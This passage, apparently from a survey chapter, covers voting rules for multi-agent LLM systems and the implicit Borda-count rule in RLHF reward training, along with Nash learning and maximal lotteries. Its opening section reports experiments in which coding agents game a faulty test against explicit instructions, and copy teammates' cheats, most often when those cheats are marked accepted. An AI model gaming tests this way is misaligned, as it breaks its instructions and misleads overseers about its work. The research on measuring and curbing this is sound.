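In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a more harmful kind of imitation in 17 preregistered experiments. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. They were told not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier code. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

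| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A record of honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Agents seem to have copied the cheat partly because its acceptance suggested that it was allowed, and partly because it showed them how to pass. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so permission mattered, but most agents still copied. Permission could also start the cheating without an example to copy. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

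Vaid then placed single cheaters in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted". The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Unlike the agents in a cascade, these agents each did something wrong, because they broke an explicit rule. But testing the model on its own would have shown a cheating rate of only 7% and missed most of the problem. The habit of cheating didn't always last. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared, and in the large networks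 no agent cheated on the second problem.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats from teammates' code, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever did on its first attempt. A developer can't assume that one good result will carry over to another model or setting.

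### What a better voting rule can fix

Most systems have used very simple rules. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, reviewed 52 systems and found that most either let one agent decide or used plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins. Plurality ignores the rest of each ranking. Suppose nine agents rank three plans:

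| Agents | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Plurality chooses A, although five of the nine agents consider it the worst plan. B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 5 to 4 and C by 7 to 2, and it also has the highest Borda score. Borda count, or any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, would fix this failure by choosing B, provided the agents report their rankings honestly.

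The choice of voting rule made little difference when Zhao and colleagues had ten copies of a model rank the answers to multiple-choice questions. They tested eight models on three sets of questions. On one set, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 75.6% with a single ballot to between 81.9% and 82.5% under six rules based on rankings, including plurality. For any one model and question set, accuracy under those six rules differed by at most 2.3 percentage points. Some models were barely more accurate under any of the six than with a single ballot.

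This is roughly what one would expect from copies that share most of their opinions. The questions also had correct answers, so the test provides little evidence about groups whose members want different things, where the choice of rule should matter more. However, Zhao and colleagues found that plurality was worse than the Borda count at ranking the worst answers at the bottom. This difference matters if the main aim is to avoid a terrible choice.

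The tests are also evidence against letting one agent decide. An extra agent that read all ten ballots usually did no better than a simple count. When the researchers replaced the ballots with random ones, Qwen2 72B's accuracy on school science questions fell from 86% to 37%, so it was mostly relying on the ballots. By contrast, most voting rules stayed accurate until four of the ten voters were answering at random.

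### Consistent agents, inconsistent majority

Even when agents are careful and honest, their majority votes can contradict each other. Suppose three agents review a change to a program. They must approve the change if it works (p) and is secure (q), and reject it otherwise.

| | Does it work? (p) | Is it secure? (q) | Approve? (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Agent 2** | Yes | No | No |
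| **Agent 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Even if every agent is consistent, the group can conclude by majority vote that a change works, that it is secure, and that it fails a standard that requires both. This problem, called the discursive dilemma, can do real damage if software stores each majority verdict as a fact, because agents that later reason from those verdicts can reach opposite conclusions.

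The group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on p and q and deriving the decision from the results, which here leads to approval, or by voting only on the decision, which leads to rejection. Neither procedure is always more accurate. If each agent judges p and q correctly 70% of the time, independently, the group approves a good change 61% of the time when it votes on p and q, and 49% of the time when it votes on the decision. But if the change works and is insecure, the group wrongly approves it 17% of the time when it votes on p and q, and 11% of the time when it votes on the decision. Voting on the decision is therefore safer where a bad approval is much worse than a delay. The designer should choose the procedure before the agents vote, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can determine the result.

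### Protecting independent judgement

In a cascade, later agents ignore their private evidence, so their votes don't reflect it and no way of counting the votes can recover it. The simplest remedy is to collect every answer before any agent sees another's. Hu and Qu's panel did this in its first round and flagged 22% of harmless items instead of 100%.

Having agents answer separately doesn't remove the errors they share from training. When the reviewers worked alone, the panel would have flagged only 9% of harmless items if their errors had been independent. Reducing the remaining errors takes different kinds of evidence. For example, one agent can run the code, another can check it against the specification, and a person can examine a sample. Vaid similarly recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. The group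 also needs at least one good candidate to choose from. In experiments by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, an agent that combined several submissions almost never delivered a cheat when an honest submission had also passed the tests, but it sometimes delivered one when no honest submission had passed.

Agents that are kept apart can't correct each other's mistakes through discussion. In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that models with about 8 billion parameters did better by voting separately, since they tended to adopt whichever argument came first. Models with 30 billion or more generally did better when they had to debate until they agreed. A designer could get some of the benefits of both approaches by recording each agent's answer before the discussion and comparing it with their answer afterwards. Hu and Qu suggest giving less weight to votes that change sharply after agents see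 shared material, though they haven't tested this. Such a rule would also penalise agents that changed their minds for good reasons, so it would need a way to check the arguments.

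## What voting rule is hidden in training on human feedback?

In the groups of agents above, somebody decided to hold a vote and chose a rule for counting it. Developers who train a model on human feedback also combine many people's judgements into one result, but their counting rule is implicit in the formula they use to fit the reward model.

If annotators all wanted the same thing and only made occasional mistakes, fitting one score to each response would be ordinary statistics, and more labels would average out the mistakes. But if 60% of annotators prefer one answer and 40% prefer another because they want different things, no pair of scores can match everyone's preference. Fitting the scores therefore means combining conflicting preferences without information about who gave which label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use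 the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This spares the majority a small nuisance, but some poorer students may not find out how they could afford college. The labels record which answer each student preferred but not how much it mattered to them, which is one way training can reduce welfare, as the next section discusses.

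### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

Let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) be the first section's Bradley–Terry probability that an annotator prefers a response with a lead of t in the score r. Every time an annotator prefers x to y, the training loss goes up by

−log σ(r(x) − r(y))

This adds about 0.13 if x leads by two points and about 2.13 if x trails by two, so confident mistakes carry a large penalty.

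Now suppose the developer has unlimited labels, can give each response any score, and draws both responses in each comparison independently from the same pool. Write P(x ≻ y) for the share of annotators who prefer x to y. For a single pair with a score gap of d = r(x) − r(y), the average loss is

−P(x ≻ y) × log σ(d) − (1 − P(x ≻ y)) × log σ(−d)

The slope of this expression is σ(d) − P(x ≻ y). Each pair therefore pulls the gap towards the point where the predicted share of votes equals the actual share. But a response takes part in many pairs, and the pulls on its score balance when

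average over y of σ(r(x) − r(y)) = average over y of P(x ≻ y)

The left-hand side is the average win rate the fitted model predicts for x, and the right-hand side is the Borda score of x. So the best fit exactly matches every response's average win rate, even where it gets individual pairs wrong.

Let f(t) be the predicted win rate of a response with fitted score t. The function f is the same for every response and always rises with t. Since f(r(x)) equals the Borda score of x, fitted scores and Borda scores rank the responses in the same order.

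Halpern traces the central equation to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rate tournament players. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the theorem for RLHF. They add a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the ranking but stops the score of a response that everyone prefers to all others from growing without limit. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives a similar result for direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

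### How the majority's favourite can lose

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The developer samples all three equally often, and a comparison of a response with itself counts as half a win.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| **B** | 40% | 50% | 100% | 63% |
| **C** | 40% | 0% | 50% | 30% |

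A is the Condorcet winner and the first choice of 60% of annotators, but B has the highest Borda score. If we set A's fitted score to 0, B gets 0.31 and C gets −1.24. The model then predicts that 42% of annotators prefer A to B and 78% prefer A to C. The true figure is 60% in both cases. The two errors cancel in A's average, which is correct at 60%, but the model wrongly predicts that most annotators prefer B to A.

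Without C, only the 60–40 contest between A and B remains, and A leads by 0.41. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, so the change of winner violates Arrow's independence condition. B wins when C makes up more than 20% of the sampled responses, and A wins when it makes up less. Whoever chooses which responses the annotators see therefore has some of the power of an agenda-setter.

Later training can magnify the result. In the ideal case, the trained policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr), where β measures how hard the developer optimises for reward. If all three responses start out equally likely, B's probability is 51% at β = 1, 82% at β = 5 and 95% at β = 10.

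B is not obviously the wrong answer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example, in which three out of five people like blue best but the Borda count picks red, and calls the result counterintuitive. But the other two people rank blue last, and nobody ranks red last. The Borda count favours responses that many people find acceptable, which some would call fair and others bland. The influence of C is much harder to defend, because every annotator prefers B to C.

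### Near-duplicate responses

Every annotator ranks C directly below B, so C could easily be a slightly worse version of B. B wins every comparison between them. Language models produce many such variants because they tend to give the same few answers in different words. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to find.

Copies of a response can change the winner even when annotators are indifferent between the copies. In the first section's cycle, B had the highest Borda score. If the model writing the responses also produces an exact copy of A, and all four responses are sampled equally, half of the samples are A or its copy. C beats A by 70 to 30, so C's score rises to 55% while B's falls to 50%, and C wins.

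*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper, had pointed out that the Borda count has this weakness. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward training has it too, and proposed a remedy. They place the responses in a space where similar texts lie close together, and give each response a weight w equal to the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response. They then minimise

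−Σ w(x) × w(y) × P(x ≻ y) × log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) × Σ w(x) × r(x)²

The first sum runs over pairs of responses and the second over single responses, and λ sets the size of the penalty on large scores. In their illustration, three responses lie at corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response close to the last corner changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the remaining 0.42 is split between the fourth response and its neighbour. The total influence of that region therefore rises only a little, from 0.375 to 0.42.

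Procaccia and colleagues prove that with these weights, the effect of adding a copy on the fitted scores shrinks toward zero as the copy gets closer to the original. In the cycle, A and its copy would share one response's weight, and B would win again. However, the weights don't make A win in the previous example. If A gets half the weight and B and C a quarter each, C is still above its 20% threshold, and B still wins. The proof assumes that annotators' scores change gradually with distance, so that two nearly identical responses split the annotators almost evenly. If everyone can see that C is worse than B, C is not a clone in this sense, however similar the wording.

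The guarantee has other conditions. Every pair of responses needs enough labels to reveal its true win rate, but in practice a response often appears in just one comparison. Each response must also have its own free score. Finally, the designer has to choose the space and the measure of distance. Halpern notes that the designer no longer has to detect duplicates but must specify when two responses count as close. That can be hard, because a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

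Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small test in which GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When they added near-copies to the data, the topic that the standard method scored highest changed from romance to art. The weighted method's scores barely changed. The researchers built this dataset to show the problem and draw no conclusion about how common near-copies are in real training data.

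### Majority labels

According to Halpern, the developers of many prominent systems collect several labels for each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority's labels as noise. Every P(x ≻ y) then becomes 0 or 1, and a response's average win rate becomes the share of rivals it beats by majority vote. Ranking responses by this share is equivalent to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win.

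In the example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A wins whether or not C is present. A clean-up step that looks purely technical has changed both the voting rule and the winner.

The Copeland rule always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, but it treats a 51–49 split like a 99–1 split. In the cycle, each response beats one rival, so all three tie. Duplicates can still change the result. If a copy of A is added to the pool, C beats both versions and wins.

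*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majority preferences when a single evaluator labels each comparison. That label is in effect a majority of one, which may not match the majority of the population. With a 60–40 split, a randomly chosen annotator gives the minority's answer 40% of the time. A reward model that generalises across many similar pairs will partly average these labels, which probably brings it back towards the Borda count.

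### Overruling a unanimous preference

When scores are unconstrained, the Borda count ranks response x above response y whenever all annotators prefer x to y. Anyone who ranks y above a third response also ranks x above it, so x does at least as well as y against every other response, and x also beats y.

Real reward models can't give each response a free score, because they have to score responses that nobody has labelled. They calculate scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every response. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest such model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that for a broad family of losses, including Bradley–Terry, there are cases where the best fit ranks two responses against the view of every single annotator. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy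 (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong value in the proof, but correcting it leaves the theorem intact.)

A small example, loosely based on their proof, uses two features, detail and humour, each scaled so that its average is zero. For 60% of annotators, a response's value is its detail plus twice its humour. The other 40% care only about having less detail. Response G is nearly identical to response F but has very slightly less detail and more humour.

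| Response | Detail | Humour | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.51 |
| **E** | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.31 |
| **F** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **G** | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.0001 |

Everyone prefers G to F, but the best fit puts a weight of about 0.20 on detail and 0.10 on humour, and so ranks F above G.

The other five pairs all split the annotators 60–40. Large score gaps on those pairs would increase the loss, because 40% of the labels would contradict a confident prediction. The disputed pairs therefore limit how large the weights can be. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* compares such a limit to a budget. F and G are so alike that ranking them correctly would hardly reduce the loss, and raising the weight on humour enough to do so would worsen the fit on the other pairs. A model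 with free scores could simply have raised G's score.

A more flexible model doesn't remove the problem in principle. *Enforcing Axioms* proves that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and bounded parameters. The proof places enough responses to determine the best-fitting function, then adds a near-copy that this function ranks wrongly. For polynomials of degree d it uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. But the proof chooses the data after fixing the model, so it doesn't show that a large network will fail on ordinary data. Majority labels don't solve the problem either. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only the majority's choices must sometimes violate unanimity.

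One could object that a large group of annotators is almost never unanimous. *Enforcing Axioms* responds by treating written principles as the voters. For example, a developer might ask for responses that are more helpful and less toxic. Two or three principles often agree, and ignoring that agreement here would mean rewarding a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than the alternative.

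The same paper finds that linear rewards do respect unanimity if, roughly, the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. Even then, the rewards can go against majority preferences. No real dataset meets this condition, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing comparisons whose differences are spread more evenly.

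### What researchers have measured

Nasipuri and colleagues looked for these failures in real people's rankings, using data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements for groups to deliberate on. In each group, five people had ranked four statements. The researchers sampled 500 groups at a time, represented each of the 2,000 statements with 768 numerical features, and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward. This reward reversed 2.2% of the pairs on which all five people agreed and 22.7% of those on which only a majority agreed.

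Most of the reversals came from the way the standard method fits the reward. Lack of data doesn't explain them, because the model was tested on the same rankings it had been fitted to. The linear form doesn't explain most of them either, because when the researchers fitted another linear reward with a method that penalises such reversals directly, it got 0.4% and 1.7% of the pairs wrong. But this was a small linear model on top of fixed features, and developers usually train a reward model's features along with its final layer.

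Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the Borda theorem in a simulation where some options were worth a lot to half the annotators and nothing to the rest. The fitted scores closely matched the Borda scores and differed from the options' average value. The researchers also trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The table shows how the models performed on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and on ordinary questions.

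| Training labels | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |

The model trained on both sets of labels had no information about which standard each annotator had applied, and it learned a compromise that still preferred a quarter of the harmful answers. This fits the idea that reward training combines conflicting votes, but it doesn't test the Borda count specifically, because the researchers didn't compare these models' rankings with Borda scores.

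None of these studies examined the reward model behind a deployed chatbot, and Ge and colleagues stress that their own results are theoretical. There are good reasons to expect deployed systems to depart from the theorem. Stanford's chapter mentions that developers may show annotators too many long or controversial responses, and that different groups of annotators may label different pairs. Each of these changes the effective voting rule, perhaps into one with no name. A developer who keeps several labels for each pair could check for such departures directly by comparing the reward model's ranking with the win rates and counting how often the ranking reverses a unanimous choice.

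## Which ways of combining human judgements would do better?

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* argues that developers should deliberately choose whose judgements to collect, in what form, and how to combine them, instead of letting the training loss determine the voting rule. According to the paper, this should make systems fairer and more widely accepted. It should also make them more accurate on factual questions, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

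Developers have often recruited annotators through crowdwork services such as Mechanical Turk, and there is little reason to think these workers resemble everyone a chatbot will affect. A developer could instead draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect others to judge for them. The feedback should take a form that is natural to give, informative about what people want, and usable in training. Sorting responses alphabetically, for example, would be easy to do and to train on but would reveal nothing about anyone's preferences.

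The paper describes two main ways to combine the answers. In the first, several annotators rank the same responses, and developers merge their rankings using an openly stated voting rule before training. In the second, developers train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, run it for a simulated population that matches the real one, and combine the predicted ratings. A group that makes up 20% of the population could then get 20% of the votes even if it supplied only 5% of the labels. But predictions would replace real votes, and they would probably be least accurate for the groups with the fewest annotators.

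### Maximal lotteries

When majorities form a cycle, any rule that picks a single response has to overrule a majority. A rule can avoid singling out one response by choosing probabilities instead. Imagine a game in which Row and Column each name a response, and Row's payoff is the majority margin, meaning the share of people who prefer Row's response minus the share who prefer Column's. In the first section's cycle, 30% rank the responses A, B, C, 40% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B. Row's payoffs are:

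| | Column names A | Column names B | Column names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row names A** | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| **Row names B** | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Row names C** | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Every response loses to some other response, so the players have to randomise. Suppose Row names A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Row's average payoff is 0.4c − 0.2b against A, 0.2a − 0.4c against B, and 0.4b − 0.4a against C. All three are zero when a = b = 2c, which gives probabilities of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. No response or other mix has a positive average payoff against this mix. It is the game's Nash equilibrium, which social choice theorists call the maximal lottery.

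With three responses in a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which is why A gets 40% despite having the lowest Borda score. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1, so in the last section's 60/40 example the lottery always picks A, with or without C. An exact copy of a response shares the original's probability and takes none from the other responses. Halpern points out that near-copies can still affect the lottery, however close they are. For example, if two near-copies do equally well against everything else and a tiny majority prefers one of them, that one gets all of their shared probability, though this hardly matters if the two really are alike.

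*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* cites a proof that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's main conditions adapted to lotteries.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model assigns a probability to every response, so a developer can train it towards the maximal lottery. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. Unlike a reward model that gives each response a single score, a preference model can represent a cycle. The training goal is a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time when compared with those of any other policy. *Jackpot!* proves that this policy is the maximal lottery, provided that indifferent annotators choose at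 random.

Nobody can write out the payoffs for every possible text, so developers approximate the equilibrium by self-play, in which the model competes against itself and its opponent improves as it does. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and the preference model estimates how likely a person is to prefer the first. Training makes the first response more likely if the estimate is above one half and less likely if it is below.

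Plain self-play can circle around the equilibrium, like the learners in Matching Pennies. Averaging all past versions of the model would solve this, but storing and running them is expensive. Munos and colleagues instead have the model play against a blend of itself and the model it started from:

blend(y) ∝ current(y)^(1 − hτ) × starting(y)^(hτ)

new(y) ∝ blend(y) × e^(h × W(y))

The symbol ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. The step size is h, and τ is the strength of the pull towards the starting model. W(y) is the probability that a person prefers response y to one drawn from the blend. If h shrinks at the right rate, the policy's distance from equilibrium falls at least as fast as 1 divided by the number of steps. However, the game penalises moving away from the starting model, so its equilibrium lies somewhere between the maximal lottery and the starting model. The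 proof also assumes that training can adjust each response's probability separately, which isn't true of a neural network. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* lists about a dozen later methods. Some guarantee only that the average of all versions of the policy converges, while others guarantee that the final version does.

*Jackpot!* tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, by asking for its favourite colour out of red, green and blue. Each training set contained 2,048 simulated comparisons. One test used the last section's five voters, where the majority prefers blue but the Borda count picks red. Standard RLHF produced a model that nearly always answered red, while self-play produced one that nearly always answered blue. When green was not an option, both models answered blue. When preferences formed a symmetrical cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third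 of the time, and the RLHF model settled on one arbitrary colour. The algorithms did what the theory predicts, at least with three one-word answers and simulated voters.

Munos and colleagues ran a more realistic test in which models summarised texts and a larger model, PaLM 2, judged the summaries. The best version of their method beat a conventional RLHF model in 60% of comparisons, while plain self-play won 49%. A version trained only against the fixed starting model won 15%, even though it beat the starting model 94% of the time, so training against an opponent that changed during training helped. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that one approach is superior, and they had not tuned the methods carefully. The test also used only one AI judge, so it provides no evidence about people who disagree.

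### How much welfare can comparisons lose?

In the last section's admissions chatbot, a richer student's mild preference counted as much as a poorer student's urgent need. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much harm this can do. They assume each response has a value between 0 and 1 for each user. A method's distortion is the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average value they could have had.

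The result depends on how consistently people choose. A user prefers x to y with probability σ(η × (value of x − value of y)), where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve and a higher η means less noise. For Nash learning, the distortion is exactly

D = (η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

For Borda-style training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it is at most D², and for large η it is at least about η, which is twice the figure for Nash learning.

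| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for Borda-style training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Noise helps because it carries information about how much people care, since they waver when little is at stake. Suppose 20% of students value advice about the Pell Grant at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value the grant advice at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The grant answer has an average value of 0.20, and each other answer has 0.08. If η is 1, the grant answer wins about 53% of its comparisons, so a sensible rule would choose it. If students are perfectly consistent, it wins only 20%.

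At η = 5, the students who need the grant choose that answer 99% of the time and the other students choose it 38% of the time, so it wins 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 ≈ 50% of its comparisons. Every other pair of answers also ties, so the win rates don't distinguish the grant answer from the other answers. A rule therefore has to guess, and with many answers it will almost always get 0.08 instead of 0.20, a ratio of 2.5. Gölz and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below D if each user gives only one comparison.

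Nash learning reaches this limit because its policy at least ties with the best policy in a direct comparison, and two policies that tie can differ in value by at most a factor of D. Borda-style training compares responses only by how each does against the pool of other responses, so the proof applies the factor twice.

The gap can widen when developers penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a response c that the starting model hardly ever writes. The scores of two other responses, a and b, then depend on how often each beats c. Response b can score higher because a tiny minority loves it, even though a is worth far more on average. The penalty stops the model from switching to c, so it picks b. Here the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η, while that of Nash learning stays at D. But this happens only when the compared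 responses come from a very different mix than the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the two mixes are the same.

All these figures are worst cases, so they don't show that Nash learning gives users more on average in practice. They also assume everyone has the same η.

### Asking people for more than one comparison

A developer may care about how welfare is distributed as well as its average. In an example from Halpern, one response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but a developer who cares about the worse-off would choose the first. Multiplying people's values instead of adding them also selects the first, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

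One comparison per annotator isn't enough to make such a choice. Suppose half the population strongly prefers long answers and the other half strongly prefers short ones. Their votes will split evenly, just as they would if nobody cared about length and everyone chose at random. Asking the same people to compare a second pair of long and short answers would distinguish the two cases. In the divided population, nearly everyone will choose the same length both times, while in the indifferent one only about half will.

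Halpern reports proofs that two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the full mix of preferences in a population, and therefore to pursue any welfare goal. The result holds if each person's value for a response is a weighted sum of known features and some further conditions are met. Asking annotators to pick the best of three responses can also work, and the time someone takes to answer may show how strongly they feel.

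Extra comparisons don't help if the method ignores which ones came from the same person. A response can also lose a majority vote against every other response. Gölz and colleagues also prove that the limit D still applies to any rule that never gives such a response more than an equal share of the probability, which includes the Borda count and maximal lotteries. In the admissions example, a slight change in the numbers would make the grant answer lose narrowly to every other answer while still being worth the most on average. A developer who wants to maximise welfare must sometimes be willing to choose such an answer, which many people would find hard to accept.

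A chatbot with some information about its users can avoid part of this conflict by giving different groups different answers. If half the users value only x and the other half value only y, any fixed policy achieves an average value of one half, but giving each group its favourite achieves 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a training method that guarantees every group on a list a distortion that approaches D or better as the data grow, even if the groups overlap. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the policy is allowed to choose, the group's distortion approaches 1.

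They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best achievable average rating was 1.08 times the average under this method and 1.28 times the average under ordinary Nash learning. Coffee is an easy case because people don't mind if others get a different one. On political questions, tailored answers could reinforce what each group already believes.

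### Letting people write the options

So far, people have only chosen among responses that somebody else supplied. Generative social choice uses a language model to write new options and predict how participants would rate them. Participants first describe their views in their own words. The model then drafts a statement that a large enough group should support, sets that group aside, and repeats the process for those who remain. The main experiment in *Generative Social Choice* (2023) used this process to produce five statements about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. Of 100 participants, 93 said that the statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly". This is encouraging, but the process does not decide between the five statements.

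People can also write the principles used in training. In constitutional AI, a model judges responses against a written list of principles, which at first came from the developer. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), about 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on them, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. This model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's own list, and did about equally well in language and mathematics. This shows that public drafting is practical, but the lower bias does not show that the model more closely matched what the public wanted.

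### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

Someone who picks the better of two answers may not be expressing a considered value. *Jackpot!* concedes that the meaning of such a choice is unclear, and notes that the same answer can suit a comedy show and be wrong for a workplace. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* asks whether people have "true" values underneath their inconsistent answers. Developers who claim to correct for people's biases could use the correction to remove feedback they dislike. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, describe a related argument that alignment needs room for deliberation and for values that change.

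One reply is that deliberation often ends without agreement, and then the group still needs a rule for making a decision. Another is that social choice theory can combine things other than preferences. For example, annotators could judge how well each response satisfies each principle on a fixed list, and the system could learn to apply each principle separately before combining the results. Bachmann and colleagues would use collective decisions much earlier, to choose what data a system learns from and whether anyone should build it. These replies answer the objection to social choice, but pairwise clicks are still a poor record of what people value.

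### If no rule is neutral, why choose one?

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining judgements can satisfy every desirable condition. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) proves similar results for systems that have only a sample of people's views on a sample of issues, as in AI training. With yes-or-no issues, majority voting on a large enough sample matches the population's views almost as well as any rule could. With three or more options per issue, no rule can satisfy sampled versions of the Pareto and independence conditions together with a condition on how it behaves as the sample grows.

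The choice can decide everything. Suppose 23 people rank three options:

| People | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count elects C. Instant-runoff voting, which removes the option with the fewest first places and counts again, elects A. Ranked pairs, which here breaks the cycle by dropping the narrowest majority, elects B. A company that preferred one of these results could choose the rule that produces it and call the process democratic.

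But refusing to choose isn't neutral either, since the standard training loss then determines the rule. Rules can still be compared despite the impossibility theorems. They differ in whether duplicates distort their results and in how much welfare they lose in the worst case. Developers can limit abuse by publishing the rule and the reasons for it before they collect any votes.

### Would people accept a random answer?

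Under the maximal lottery in the 30/40/30 cycle, two people who ask the same question can get different answers, and one in five gets C. That may be fine for film recommendations, but it would be alarming for a question about drug doses. However, the output of language models is already partly random, and the lottery only needs to mix responses when no single one beats all the others. On a controversial question, a fixed answer would always leave out the same considerations. Developers who want to avoid randomness can use a voting rule that picks several winners and have the model present them all in one answer.

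Maximal lotteries can still leave a minority with nothing, which weakens the fairness argument for them. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A, the lottery picks A every time. Munos and colleagues argue that Nash learning better reflects the diversity of human preferences, but their example is a cycle rather than a simple split like this one. To give each view its share of the answers, a developer would need a different rule, such as using the favourite answer of a randomly chosen annotator.

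### Does the model follow the result?

Even a perfect voting rule only sets a target for training. Halpern stresses that a reward model can have all the desired properties and still produce a policy that lacks them, for example because heavy optimisation magnifies small differences in the scores. Nash learning does not rely on a single score for each response, but its preference model can be wrong about unfamiliar prompts and about people unlike its annotators.

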